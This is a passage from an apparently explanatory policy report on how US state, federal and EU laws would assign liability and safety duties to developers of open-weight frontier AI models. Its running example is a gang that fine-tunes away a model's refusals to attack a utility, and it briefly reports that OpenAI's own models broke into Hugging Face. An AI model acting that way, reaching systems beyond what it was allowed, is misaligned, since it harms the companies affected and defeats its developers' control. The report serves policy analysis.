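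Section 5(d) does seem to extend liability in one kind of case. The Act excludes models built and used for a single, well-defined task. If the gang had distilled the weights into a small program that could only attack one brand of control system, that program might not be a frontier model, so section 5(b) might not apply. Section 5(d) probably would, because it covers any model derived from the weights.

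Courts often let a specific rule override a general one, and they avoid readings that make a clause pointless. Both practices favour treating 5(d) as the only rule for published weights, which would leave open-weight developers better protected in some respects than closed ones. But 5(d) doesn't explicitly replace 5(b), and a court that looked at the institute's summary might conclude that the drafters meant to add liability. The Act also never defines the term "high-capability AI model" used in 5(d), though it presumably means a frontier model.

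The company would be liable for the utility attack on either reading, because the attack came two years after release and developers know that people remove refusals and use models for hacking. If the attack had come in the sixth year, the company would owe nothing on the narrow reading, but on the broad reading it would be liable for as long as anyone used the weights. An insurer can price five years of risk more easily than an unlimited period, which matters to a company deciding whether to publish. A legislature could settle the question by adding "instead of" or "in addition to" subsection (b).

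### The institute's product liability bill

The Future of Life Institute's second model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would also take effect only if a state enacted it. It declares frontier models to be products and their developers to be manufacturers, which would settle whether a file of weights can be a product. It has no catastrophe threshold, so the family of the patient who died could sue even if the blackout had harmed nobody else. They would have to prove that the model was defective, which the ARCH Act doesn't require.

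The developer can escape liability if it proves that someone else substantially altered the model and that the alteration was the proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause close enough for the law to assign responsibility. The exception doesn't cover routine fine-tuning or changes that the developer "knew or should have known the release would enable". Removing refusals is an obvious example of such a change. The developer would have a better argument if the gang had added an ability that nobody could have expected from the original model, but a few hundred dollars of fine-tuning is unlikely to do that.

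The case would then depend on whether the model was defective. The bill would require courts to consider whether the model's safeguards were "reasonably robust" against removal by fine-tuning, and whether the developer tested for such removal before publishing the weights. Courts would also consider monitoring, access controls and plans for withdrawing the model, most of which a developer gives up by publishing the weights. Because courts would weigh these factors, an open release wouldn't automatically be defective. But a capable open-weight model would be hard to defend, because users can remove its safeguards.

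The bill also requires developers to keep records for six years, including logs of how the model behaved. If a developer can't produce the relevant records, the court may assume they would have hurt its case. The company has no logs from the gang's computers. A court might excuse the company because it never had those records, or it might decide that the company chose to give up the ability to keep them by publishing the weights. The second approach would give developers less reason to publish weights as a way of making harm harder to trace.

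### The AI LEAD Act and newer federal bills

The *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937), a U.S. Senate bill, would create federal product liability for every kind of AI system, with no minimum size and no exemption for free models. Senators Dick Durbin (D) and Josh Hawley (R) introduced it in September 2025, and the Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

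The bill would let victims sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. They could also bring a strict liability claim if the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when someone used or misused it in a foreseeable way. To prove a design defect, they would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The bill's definition of "design" includes the choice of training data, so the utility's lawyers might argue that the company should have left out material on attacking control systems. The definition doesn't mention the decision to publish weights, and a court might not accept a closed release as an alternative design.

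A developer has some protection if a deployer made a "substantial modification". The gang counts as a deployer, because the term covers anyone who uses the system for their own purposes. But the protection has three limits:

- The developer must not have authorised or reasonably anticipated the change. An open licence authorises modification, and developers expect people to remove refusals.
- The change must have been the sole cause of the harm. The gang also relied on abilities that the company had trained into the model.
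- The protection covers only strict liability claims, so victims could still sue for careless design.

The company would therefore get little help from this clause, although it could still win if the victims failed to prove carelessness or a defect.

It is also unclear whether the utility could sue. The bill's definition of harm includes financial injury, and its headings refer to "harm to business or consumer", but its section on lawsuits allows only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals to bring them. The dead patient's family could sue, but the utility, as a company, might have no claim under the bill for its ruined equipment. If Congress passed the bill, it would apply to every lawsuit filed afterwards, even over earlier conduct, so developers could be liable for weights they had already published and could not take back.

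Newer federal proposals deal mainly with AI agents that break into computers. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley announced a bill in late September 2026 to make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy then introduced legislation with both civil and criminal liability for hacking by agents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, so it is harder to prove than carelessness. To prove recklessness, the utility would need something like a pre-release test in which the model disabled a simulated power network. In the House, Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers,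 according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

Congress could also override state laws. A House draft from June 2026 would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. The ARCH Act could therefore lose its effect soon after a state passed it.

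### Shields for developers

The Illinois General Assembly considered the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), under which a developer would not be liable for critical harms unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. A developer could qualify for this protection by publishing a safety protocol, following it before release and publishing a report on its safety tests. It could also qualify by accepting the EU's safety requirements for frontier models or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models, if it had a similar protocol.

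An open-weight developer could meet these conditions as easily as a closed one. The developer has to explain in the protocol how it protects unreleased weights, but released weights need no protection. It has to describe monitoring only to the extent that it deploys the model itself.

However, the shield would not cover the utility attack, because the attack did not cause critical harm. Critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. It must also come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from criminal conduct by a model "with no meaningful human intervention". The gang caused too little damage and directed the attack itself, so existing tort law would apply. If the gang had instead released an agent that did $2 billion of damage without supervision, the shield might have protected the developer. Developers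 would thus have more protection when a model acted with less human involvement.

OpenAI supported Illinois bill SB3444 and Anthropic opposed it, according to PPC Land (2026). Its sponsor, Senator Bill Cunningham, said in April 2026 that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief from liability. The bill missed its committee deadline, and on 22 May the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). In July Illinois enacted a different law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which regulates large developers but doesn't give victims a right to sue, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

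In April 2025, the R Street Institute recommended that Congress consider liability protection specifically for open-source developers, with the level of protection depending on a model's risk. Developers of lower-risk models, such as educational tools, would get broad protection when someone else misused their work. The R Street Institute (2025) repeated the recommendation that July, but no bill includes it.

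The proposal doesn't specify what protection riskier models would get, who would classify them or whether a model's class could change after release. A model that can help shut down a power utility would presumably not be in the lowest tier, so the company could not rely on protection from liability. Classification would also be difficult, because fine-tuning can make an open-weight model more dangerous than it was when its developer assessed it.

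### What the proposals mean for security teams

The proposals differ widely in how they treat deployers, such as a security team that self-hosts a model:

| Proposal | Could the team be liable for harm from a model it runs? |
|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Not as a user, and it would have become a developer only through very expensive fine-tuning |
| ARCH Act | Not under the Act, unless it belongs to a frontier developer |
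| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Yes, jointly with the developer, if the model is defective and the team's actions were a proximate cause |
| AI LEAD Act | Yes, if it substantially modifies or deliberately misuses the model, or if the developer can't be made to pay |
| SB 3444 | The bill protects only developers, so existing law applies |
| R Street's shields | The proposal concerns only developers |

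The last condition in the AI LEAD Act is the most important for open-weight models. If a developer is bankrupt or beyond the reach of American courts, the deployer can be liable to the same extent as the developer would have been. A hospital that ran a foreign open-weight model could have to pay for a defect it didn't create. The bill would also require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers. Those who didn't would be banned from deploying their systems there, but the ban wouldn't remove copies that hospitals had already downloaded.

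### Should the original developer pay?

Nobody could recall the weights once the company published them, so that decision was the last chance to keep the model away from the gang. The gang is also unlikely to have $700 million. The Future of Life Institute argues that strict liability would give developers a powerful reason to make models safe before release. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, made a similar argument against the Illinois shield. PPC Land reports that he told Politico "we need the threat of liability".

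The institute also argues that victims can't prove carelessness because the evidence is inside the developers' labs. This is less true of published weights, since the utility's experts could download the model and test it. They would still need internal records to find out what the company knew. If the police had not found the gang's computers, a claim under the ARCH Act would probably have failed, just as a negligence claim would.

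Some legal scholars object to special treatment for open releases. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, argues that open-source systems should meet the same standards as proprietary ones, with a narrow safe harbour for genuine non-commercial research. Choi, in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, compares immunity for open releases to an old, discredited rule that charities could not be sued. On this view, giving something away doesn't excuse the harm it does. This argument supports equal treatment, but it doesn't establish that either kind of developer should be liable without fault.

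The main argument against holding the original developer liable is that other people may have had more control over the harm. The International Center for Law & Economics warns against assuming that initial developers are always in the best position to bear liability, because different firms often build and assemble the parts of an AI system. Suppose the gang had used a specialised hacking tool that a start-up had made by fine-tuning the company's weights and then published. The ARCH Act would exempt the start-up unless it was a frontier developer, and the company would have to pay for harm caused by abilities the start-up had added. The start-up might still be liable under other laws, but it would have less reason to be careful than if the Act covered it.

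Under strict liability, a court also does not weigh the good that a release does, though it can in a negligence case. Under the ARCH Act, it would make no difference if another utility had used the same weights to find and fix the flaw that the gang exploited. The Act also has no exception for help that was available elsewhere, whereas SB 1047 excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably have found without the model. If the gang could have used an equally good model from another developer, making this company pay would compensate the victims but would not have prevented the attack.

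Gomes notes that the cheap fine-tuning that removed safeguards from open weights also worked on a closed OpenAI model, through the company's own fine-tuning service. Gomes concludes that restricting open releases leaves the underlying weakness in place. Unlike a developer that has published its weights, however, a closed developer can screen fine-tuning requests and shut down the resulting model.

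Much of this disagreement is about what strict liability would add to negligence. If the company could have prevented the attack with a reasonable precaution, such as testing a fine-tuned copy or delaying the release until utilities had patched their systems, negligence law can already hold it responsible, at least in principle. Strict liability would also cover attacks that happened even though the company took every reasonable precaution. The company could have avoided paying for those attacks only by publishing a weaker model or none at all. Strict liability is therefore easier to defend the more the weights help attackers beyond what existing tools already offer.

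A liable developer must also be able to pay damages. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Politico that the law should require AI companies to carry insurance, which would push insurers to estimate the risks realistically. PPC Land compares this with nuclear power in the US, where operators fund shared insurance pools that paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Weil doubts that governments should copy the nuclear model and cover the largest AI losses themselves, because there is no agreement yet on which safety rules would prevent an AI disaster. None of the bills above requires developers to carry insurance, so victims of a very large attack could win their case and still receive only part of the damages.

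## What do safety laws require of large developers, and can published weights comply?

Safety laws prescribe precautions in advance, whereas liability rules let developers choose their own. Current safety laws and bills contain four main kinds of duty: publishing safety plans and reporting incidents, testing models before release, monitoring or vetting users, and keeping the ability to shut a model down. A developer that publishes its weights can still write a plan and run tests, but it can't monitor people who run their own copies or shut those copies down. American states have so far enacted mainly duties to publish and report, which open-weight developers can meet. The EU's AI Act imposes further duties, as would some bills in Congress.

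### Publishing plans and reporting incidents

California's SB 53, the successor to the vetoed SB 1047, took effect in January 2026. It covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how they reduce the risk and how they protect unreleased weights from theft. A catastrophe means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of property damage.

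Every covered developer must also publish a report on each new model by the model's release and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation.

These requirements don't stop a developer from publishing weights. SB 53's definition of release includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so a developer that publishes weights has much the same paperwork as one that sells access. The security requirement is easier to meet, since public weights need no protection from theft.

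Regulators will probably learn less from incident reports about open-weight models than from those about closed models. A developer that publishes its weights has no logs of private use, so it has to wait for a victim, the police or a journalist to find out which model an attacker used. It may therefore report fewer incidents even if people misuse its model more.

New York's RAISE Act came closer to restricting open releases. In June 2025 legislators passed a version that banned developers from releasing a frontier model if the release would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Open-weight developers would have found it harder to show that a model was safe enough, because anyone could remove its refusals. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to replace much of the text, including the ban, with rules like California's. The amended act takes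 effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of state and federal rules by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

Illinois's law, enacted in July 2026, has the same deadline and maximum penalty and also requires independent outside audits. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the core of all three states' laws.

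### Testing before release

The California and New York laws require developers to describe how they assess their models, but they don't set a test that a model must pass. Developers of open-weight and closed models can both run tests before release, but a realistic test has to include different things for each kind of model.

Testers of a closed model can reasonably leave its filters and account checks on, since an attacker has to get past them. Testers of an open-weight model need to fine-tune a copy to remove its refusals, as an attacker would, and then measure what it can do. The same model might therefore pass when hosted and fail when its weights are published. The timing of the tests also matters, because the developer of a closed model can fix a problem that testers find after launch.

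The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, takes account of the difference. Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it in July 2026 with supporters from both parties, including Democrat Lori Trahan. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and sorts them into three tiers:

- All frontier developers would have to publish a report on each new model and report incidents within 72 hours.
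- Large developers would also have to publish and follow a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. A developer is large if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- Very large developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed outside organisation to assess their safety work at least every six months.

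Suppose a company launches a hosted model in March and publishes its weights in September. The bill lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a significant change in how a developer offers a model. Such a change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, so the company would have to publish a second report by the time the weights came out. It could owe up to $1 million for each day the report was late. The Commerce Department would write the detailed criteria for a substantial change.

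The outside assessors would ask whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. A developer could point to the hospitals and utilities that would use the weights to defend themselves, as it could in a negligence case. It's less clear whether a developer could argue that attackers can already get the same help from other models. The bill excludes publicly available help with cyber weapons. It also has a separate exclusion for information available elsewhere, but this applies only if people can get the information from something other than a foundation model, the bill's term for a general-purpose model. So a developer might not be able to dismiss a risk just because an earlier open-weight model poses it too.

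The assessors couldn't veto a release, though they would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

### How the federal bills would affect state laws

Obernolte and Trahan had tried a broader approach in June 2026 with a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would have covered only frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue, exempting a university or small non-profit that published a very large model. Large developers would have needed outside audits every six months. Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC* that the draft relied on these audits and gave no federal agency the power to block a release. The draft would also have set up a voluntary testing programme for general-purpose models.

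The draft allowed fines of $1 million per violation per day, so a developer that ignored one duty for a year could owe $365 million. Experts disagree about whether these penalties are stricter than those in state law. Zweifel-Keegan reads the state laws as capping a developer's total liability for an incident at $1 million to $3 million. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the federal penalties may be lighter, because the state laws don't clearly limit a continuing violation to one fine per day.

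The draft would also have barred states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper, concludes that this could override all three state frontier laws. States could still have regulated how people use AI systems, but many state laws don't separate development from use. For example, a rule about how a company offers a chatbot would probably have survived, but a rule that required changes to the chatbot's training might not have.

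The FRONTIER Act would indefinitely bar states from imposing new duties on developers about transparency, outside audits or incident reporting on catastrophic risk. It would preserve general laws that don't single out AI developers, so a hospital could still sue for negligence.

Neither proposal has become law. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that in August 2026 Democrat Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a September committee vote on the Act and wanted to add rules on containing models during tests. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the bills had reached the House floor. The Senate draft that Stan describes would let the federal government block unsafe models, and the FRONTIER Act would let it do so in an emergency. A block on a model's weights is fully effective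 only if it comes before they are published.

### The EU's open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models that a developer offers in the EU, wherever the developer is based. The developer must write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties began in August 2025 for new models, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

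Developers of free and open-source models don't have to write the documentation or provide the information for other companies, and those outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. To qualify, they must publish the weights and details of the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The Commission's guidance excludes licences that ban commercial use or impose extra conditions on services with very many users, so some well-known open-weight models don't qualify.

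The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. This is a tenth of the American threshold, though a developer can try to rebut the presumption. Developers of these models also have to:

- test them, including by simulating attacks on them
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the models against theft and tampering.

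An open-weight developer can do the testing and report the incidents it hears about. Reducing the risk is harder, because many of the usual measures work only on a hosted model. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show compliance, lists measures such as filtering requests, limiting access to vetted users and holding back the weights at first. It also lists leaving dangerous material out of the training data, a measure that still works after the weights are published. The code no longer requires developers to secure the weights once they are public.

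The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though a recall can't reach copies that people have already downloaded.

People who modify a model rarely take over these duties. Under the Commission's guidance, they normally count as its developer only if the modification used more than a third of the computing used in the original training. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The Act therefore leaves most of the responsibility with the original developer, much as several of the liability bills do.

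### Monitoring users and shutting models down

A developer that publishes weights can monitor and vet only the people who use its own service. A law could instead require cloud companies that host the weights to monitor their users, but this would not cover an attacker who runs the model on private hardware.

Keeping a model closed doesn't guarantee good monitoring. OpenAI took around ten days to identify that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, according to *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya.

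Days after OpenAI disclosed that break-in, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced another U.S. House bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would require companies to be able to stop a model, cut off its users, suspend accounts that pose a risk and shut the model down completely. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to use these powers after certain incidents, such as a model causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage in a way its developer or operator did not intend. Penalties could reach $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and $20 million a day for ignoring an order.

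The bill would cover a company only if it met all of these conditions:

- It runs an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop.
- It offers the system to others through a hosted service or a similar interface.
- It earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year.

The bill would therefore not cover a company that only published weights. It could cover a cloud provider that sold access to someone else's open-weight model, because the conditions don't require the company to have trained the model.

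The difficult case is a company that both sells access to a model and publishes its weights. SB 1047's shutdown clause applied only to copies under the developer's control. The Kill Switch Act has no such limit, so taken literally, it would require the company to be able to shut down copies on other people's computers, which is impossible. The department would more likely apply the duty only to the hosted service. The department would also have to update the bill's definitions every year, taking into account how companies make weights available, and it could use those updates to exempt open releases or to cover more of them.

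Rep. Ted Lieu's concern so far has been closed models. *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) quotes him as saying that "advanced closed-weight models" are already hacking other companies. In *AI Is Already Too Powerful*, Lieu also argues that the government needs a dedicated shutdown procedure, because it had to improvise with export controls when it wanted Anthropic's models offline in June 2026.

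The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary a different emergency power, to suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of up to 90 days. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation could lead to ten years in prison. The Secretary could limit an order to particular users or purposes, so a vetted security team might keep access to a closed model that was suspended for everyone else.

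These orders would normally extend to fine-tuned copies of a model, but they would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew about the order and acted "in concert or participation" with them. A hospital or criminal gang that kept running a copy it had downloaded months earlier would probably not be acting in concert with anyone. The order could stop the developer from distributing more copies or publishing an update, and perhaps stop a website from helping it do so, but attackers and defenders could keep using the copies they already had.

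The table compares the rules by the duties they contain:

| Rule | Main threshold | Main duties | Maximum fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Publish and report | $1 million per violation | In force |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 10^26 operations; more duties for large developers | Publish and report | $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
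| Illinois law | 10^26 operations; more duties for large developers | Publish, report and undergo audits | $3 million for repeat violations | Enacted July 2026 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations for systemic risk | Test, reduce risks and report; recall if ordered | 3% of turnover or €15 million | In force for general-purpose models |
| Great American AI Act | 10^26 operations and $50 million revenue | Publish, report and undergo audits | $1 million per violation per day | Discussion draft |
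| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 operations; three tiers | Publish, assess risk, report and undergo audits; suspend if ordered | $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an order | Bill |
| AI Kill Switch Act | $100 million of computing and $500 million revenue | Suspend risky accounts and keep a shutdown ability | $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order | Bill |

### Does the voluntary federal framework cover open-weight models?

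In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, participating developers share a model with the federal government before public release, and officials assess its risks to national security and cybersecurity. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) adds that the government can get access up to 30 days before release and that the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

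The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes the framework as a review of certain closed models that has "reportedly" left out open-source ones so far. That exclusion is unconfirmed, and The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't easily check which models it covers. The Future of Privacy Forum's description refers to "certain frontier AI developers" without distinguishing between open and closed releases.

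If the report is right, the gap falls in the weeks before release, the only time when officials' findings could keep a model's weights private. An American developer could still volunteer an open-weight model for testing, if the government would accept it, but a voluntary scheme would not require the developer to wait for the results.

### Mandatory testing for all sufficiently capable models

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a compulsory version in July 2026. All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, would have to undergo tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. (Alignment risks come from a model acting against its developers' or users' intentions.) Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. At the time, some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight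 models, and critics had accused Anthropic of wanting to ban open-weight models to protect its business. In a statement published by Anthropic, Amodei denied the accusation and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

Amodei argues that regulators should test whether an open-weight model adds risk and whether its developer can reduce it, rather than decide in advance. That is fairer than a ban based on openness alone. But the result would depend on what counts as a pass, which the statement doesn't specify. If testers had to assume that users would remove an open-weight model's refusals, applying the same rule to open and closed models could still block many more open releases than closed ones.

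Critics could object that Anthropic can pay for testing more easily than a small open-source team can. Mishcon de Reya reports the suspicion that large labs want compliance costs that only they can afford. The firm thinks Amodei's exemption for smaller developers is the right structure, but says AI labs shouldn't set the threshold alone. The objection is strongest for a developer that spends heavily on one model and gives it away, because it has no sales to cover the tests. A threshold based on computing could also miss dangerous models, since a small team might build one without crossing it as training becomes more efficient. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it.

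An American testing rule can't stop a developer in China from publishing weights. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, its leading open-weight model, according to The Next Web. The model refused none of the tasks when the non-profit SaferAI tested it on offensive hacking and hazardous biology. The US could forbid American companies to use untested foreign models, but Amodei himself points out that attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Such a ban would stop hospitals and banks from using the models, while criminals would still have access to them.

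Mishcon de Reya says that restrictions on weights do little to stop anyone who can afford to train a model or is able to steal one, though they do hinder less capable attackers. The firm still thinks a rule based on capability is easier to justify legally than one based on openness.

Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, which would require the Chinese government's agreement. He thinks limited cooperation may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks made with AI. This reasoning applies less well to cybersecurity, because a pandemic would threaten the country that started it, whereas governments routinely use hacking tools against each other and may not want to give them up. Without such an agreement, mandatory testing would mainly delay or prevent open releases by developers the law can reach.

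## Do these rules make developers publish fewer weights or charge more?

In theory, liability rules and safety duties should both lead developers to publish fewer model weights, because liability rules raise what a developer might have to pay after release and safety duties add costs before it. The evidence is less clear. No American state has made frontier developers strictly liable. Between 2024 and 2026, Western developers cut back on open releases and then resumed them, apparently more for commercial and safety reasons than for legal ones.

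### Expected liability and limited assets

In an example with invented numbers, a published model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss, and its developer must pay for any such loss that occurs within five years, as the ARCH Act might require. The developer's expected cost is 0.1% of $10 billion, or $10 million, a year, and $50 million over the five years. If publishing would bring the developer $50 million, perhaps by attracting cloud customers, the expected liability cancels the gain and the developer has no financial reason to publish.

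A developer with $1 billion in assets can't lose more than that, whatever a court awards. Its expected cost is about $5 million, so it would still expect to gain $45 million from publishing the same model. The rule would therefore mainly deter the company that could compensate the victims.

Limited assets also weaken a developer's incentive to be careful. If $10 million of extra testing would halve the risk, it would save the larger developer $25 million in expected liability but the smaller one only $2.5 million, so only the larger developer would pay for the tests.

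The result depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows. With a yearly risk of 0.01%, the larger developer's expected cost would fall to $5 million and it would publish too. If victims could prove in only half of all cases which model the attackers used, the expected cost would halve. Keeping the model closed also carries some liability, so the decision depends on how much more liability publishing would add. If selling access to the same model carried an expected cost of $20 million, publishing it would add only $30 million. Under a negligence rule, even a careful developer would have to pay lawyers and might lose a case it should have won.

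### Insurance and compliance costs

Insurance replaces a small chance of a ruinous payment with a regular premium. An insurer that accepted the figures above would charge about $10 million a year for the full $10 billion of cover, plus a margin for its costs and profit. If the law required this cover, the smaller developer would pay nearly as much as the larger one and lose its advantage. Without that requirement, the smaller developer has little reason to insure against losses beyond its own assets.

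The insurer would first have to estimate the risk, but it would have few records of catastrophes involving published weights, whereas car insurers can study millions of accidents. If the true yearly risk was 0.1% but the insurer feared it was 0.2%, it would double the premium, and publishing would no longer be profitable. It might also refuse to cover open releases because nobody can recall them.

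A developer has to pay compliance costs even if its model never harms anyone, and many of these costs don't shrink with the size of the company. A $2 million bill for lawyers and audits would take 4% of a $50 million gain from publishing, but all of a $2 million gain. The AI researcher Andrew Ng made a similar complaint about California's SB 1047 in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, objecting that developers would need lawyers to help them comply with "ambiguous and unreasonable requirements".

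Legislators try to protect small firms by setting thresholds. SB 1047's supporters said its cost threshold would exclude the vast majority of start-ups, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Opponents replied that start-ups would suffer anyway, because they build on models that larger companies give away.

A threshold based on cost can also become outdated quickly. R Street's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* points out that computing gets cheaper so fast that a competitor could train a model six months later and escape regulation. In that case the rule might delay the publication of a dangerous model by a few months and change who publishes it.

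### A formal model of the decision to publish

In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) treat the decision as a game between two companies. The "generalist" has a general-purpose model, and the "specialist" can fine-tune it for a particular market. Before they start, a regulator announces how open a model must be to count as open-source and what penalty the generalist pays if its model falls short. The penalty applies to closed models because the paper is about exemptions for open-source models, like the one in the EU AI Act. It can be just the cost of the paperwork that exempt developers avoid.

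The companies first agree on how to divide the revenue. The generalist then chooses an openness level between 0 and 1, where 0 means no release and 1 means that everything is public and free of restrictions. A hosted service is near 0, and published weights are higher. Finally, the specialist decides how much to improve the model. More openness makes fine-tuning cheaper for the specialist, but the specialist also pays more of the cost of running the model.

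With the notation simplified, the generalist's payoff is:

(gw + s(1 − w))R − kw − hR(1 − w) − p

- w is the openness level.
- R is the revenue from the finished model, which rises with its performance.
- s is the generalist's negotiated share of that revenue, which it loses as the model becomes more open.
- g is the reputational benefit of openness, as a fraction of revenue.
- k is the quality of the original model. Better models cost more to document and release safely.
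- h is the cost of hosting, also as a fraction of revenue.
- p is the penalty, which the generalist pays only if w is below the regulator's threshold, t.

If the regulator imposes no penalty, a generalist with a strong model keeps it closed, because it can sell subscriptions without a specialist's help. A generalist with a weaker model often chooses partial openness so that a specialist will improve it. Qiu and colleagues compare this with the ratings of 15 real models on a chatbot leaderboard and find that higher-rated models tend to have more closed components. The pattern is loose, though, and Llama 3 was both rated slightly higher than GPT-4 and slightly more open.

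A closed generalist will open its model in response to a penalty only if p is larger than t(sR + k − gR − hR). Here sR is the sales it would lose, k is the cost of release, gR is the reputation it would gain, and hR is the hosting costs it would save. The formula assumes that revenue is the same whether the model is open or closed, although the specialist would improve an open model more.

A penalty below this level is wasteful because the generalist pays it and changes nothing. If the penalty and the threshold are both very high, the generalist may not release the model at all. But when the original model is weak, a well-chosen penalty can benefit both companies. In one worked example, the generalist would keep its model almost fully closed without regulation, and each company would get a payoff of about 0.048. With a threshold of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.05, the generalist opens the model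 and the specialist improves its performance from 0.10 to 0.27. The generalist's payoff rises to 0.058 and the specialist's to 0.109. When the original model is strong, openness can still encourage the specialist to innovate, but it leaves the generalist worse off.

These numbers illustrate the model and are not estimates from real companies. The model also omits competition between generalists and harm to third parties, so it can predict how a developer might respond to a rule but not whether the rule is worthwhile.

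### What changes if the penalty falls on open models

Most of the proposed liability laws would instead raise the developer's expected payments for publishing the weights. Qiu and colleagues don't analyse this case, but their payoff formula can be adapted by charging p when openness is at or above the threshold.

The threshold then discourages developers from making their models open enough to reach it. A developer that would otherwise have published its weights can publish and pay, close the model, or make it as open as possible without reaching the threshold, which might mean letting selected partners fine-tune the model on the developer's own servers.

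Suppose that, compared with offering an ordinary hosted service, publishing is worth $50 million more to a developer and a partly open release just below the threshold is worth $30 million more. The developer would still publish if the penalty were $15 million, but would choose the partly open release if it were above $20 million, even though publishing would be worth more than the hosted service until the penalty reached $50 million. The larger developer in the earlier example, with $50 million of expected liability, would stop publishing, while the smaller one would publish and accept its $5 million.

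Reversing the penalty also changes which models the rule affects. A developer that would have kept its model closed pays nothing and changes nothing. In the game, developers keep their strongest models closed even without a penalty on openness, so the penalty would mostly affect models somewhat behind the frontier. These are less dangerous than the best models, but they are also the ones that a hospital's security team could have downloaded.

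Unlike a fixed penalty, real liability grows with the harm a model can do, so it would be higher for a capable model than for a weak one. A developer could respond by publishing a smaller model, which would leave the number of open releases unchanged but make them less useful.

### The predictions about SB 1047

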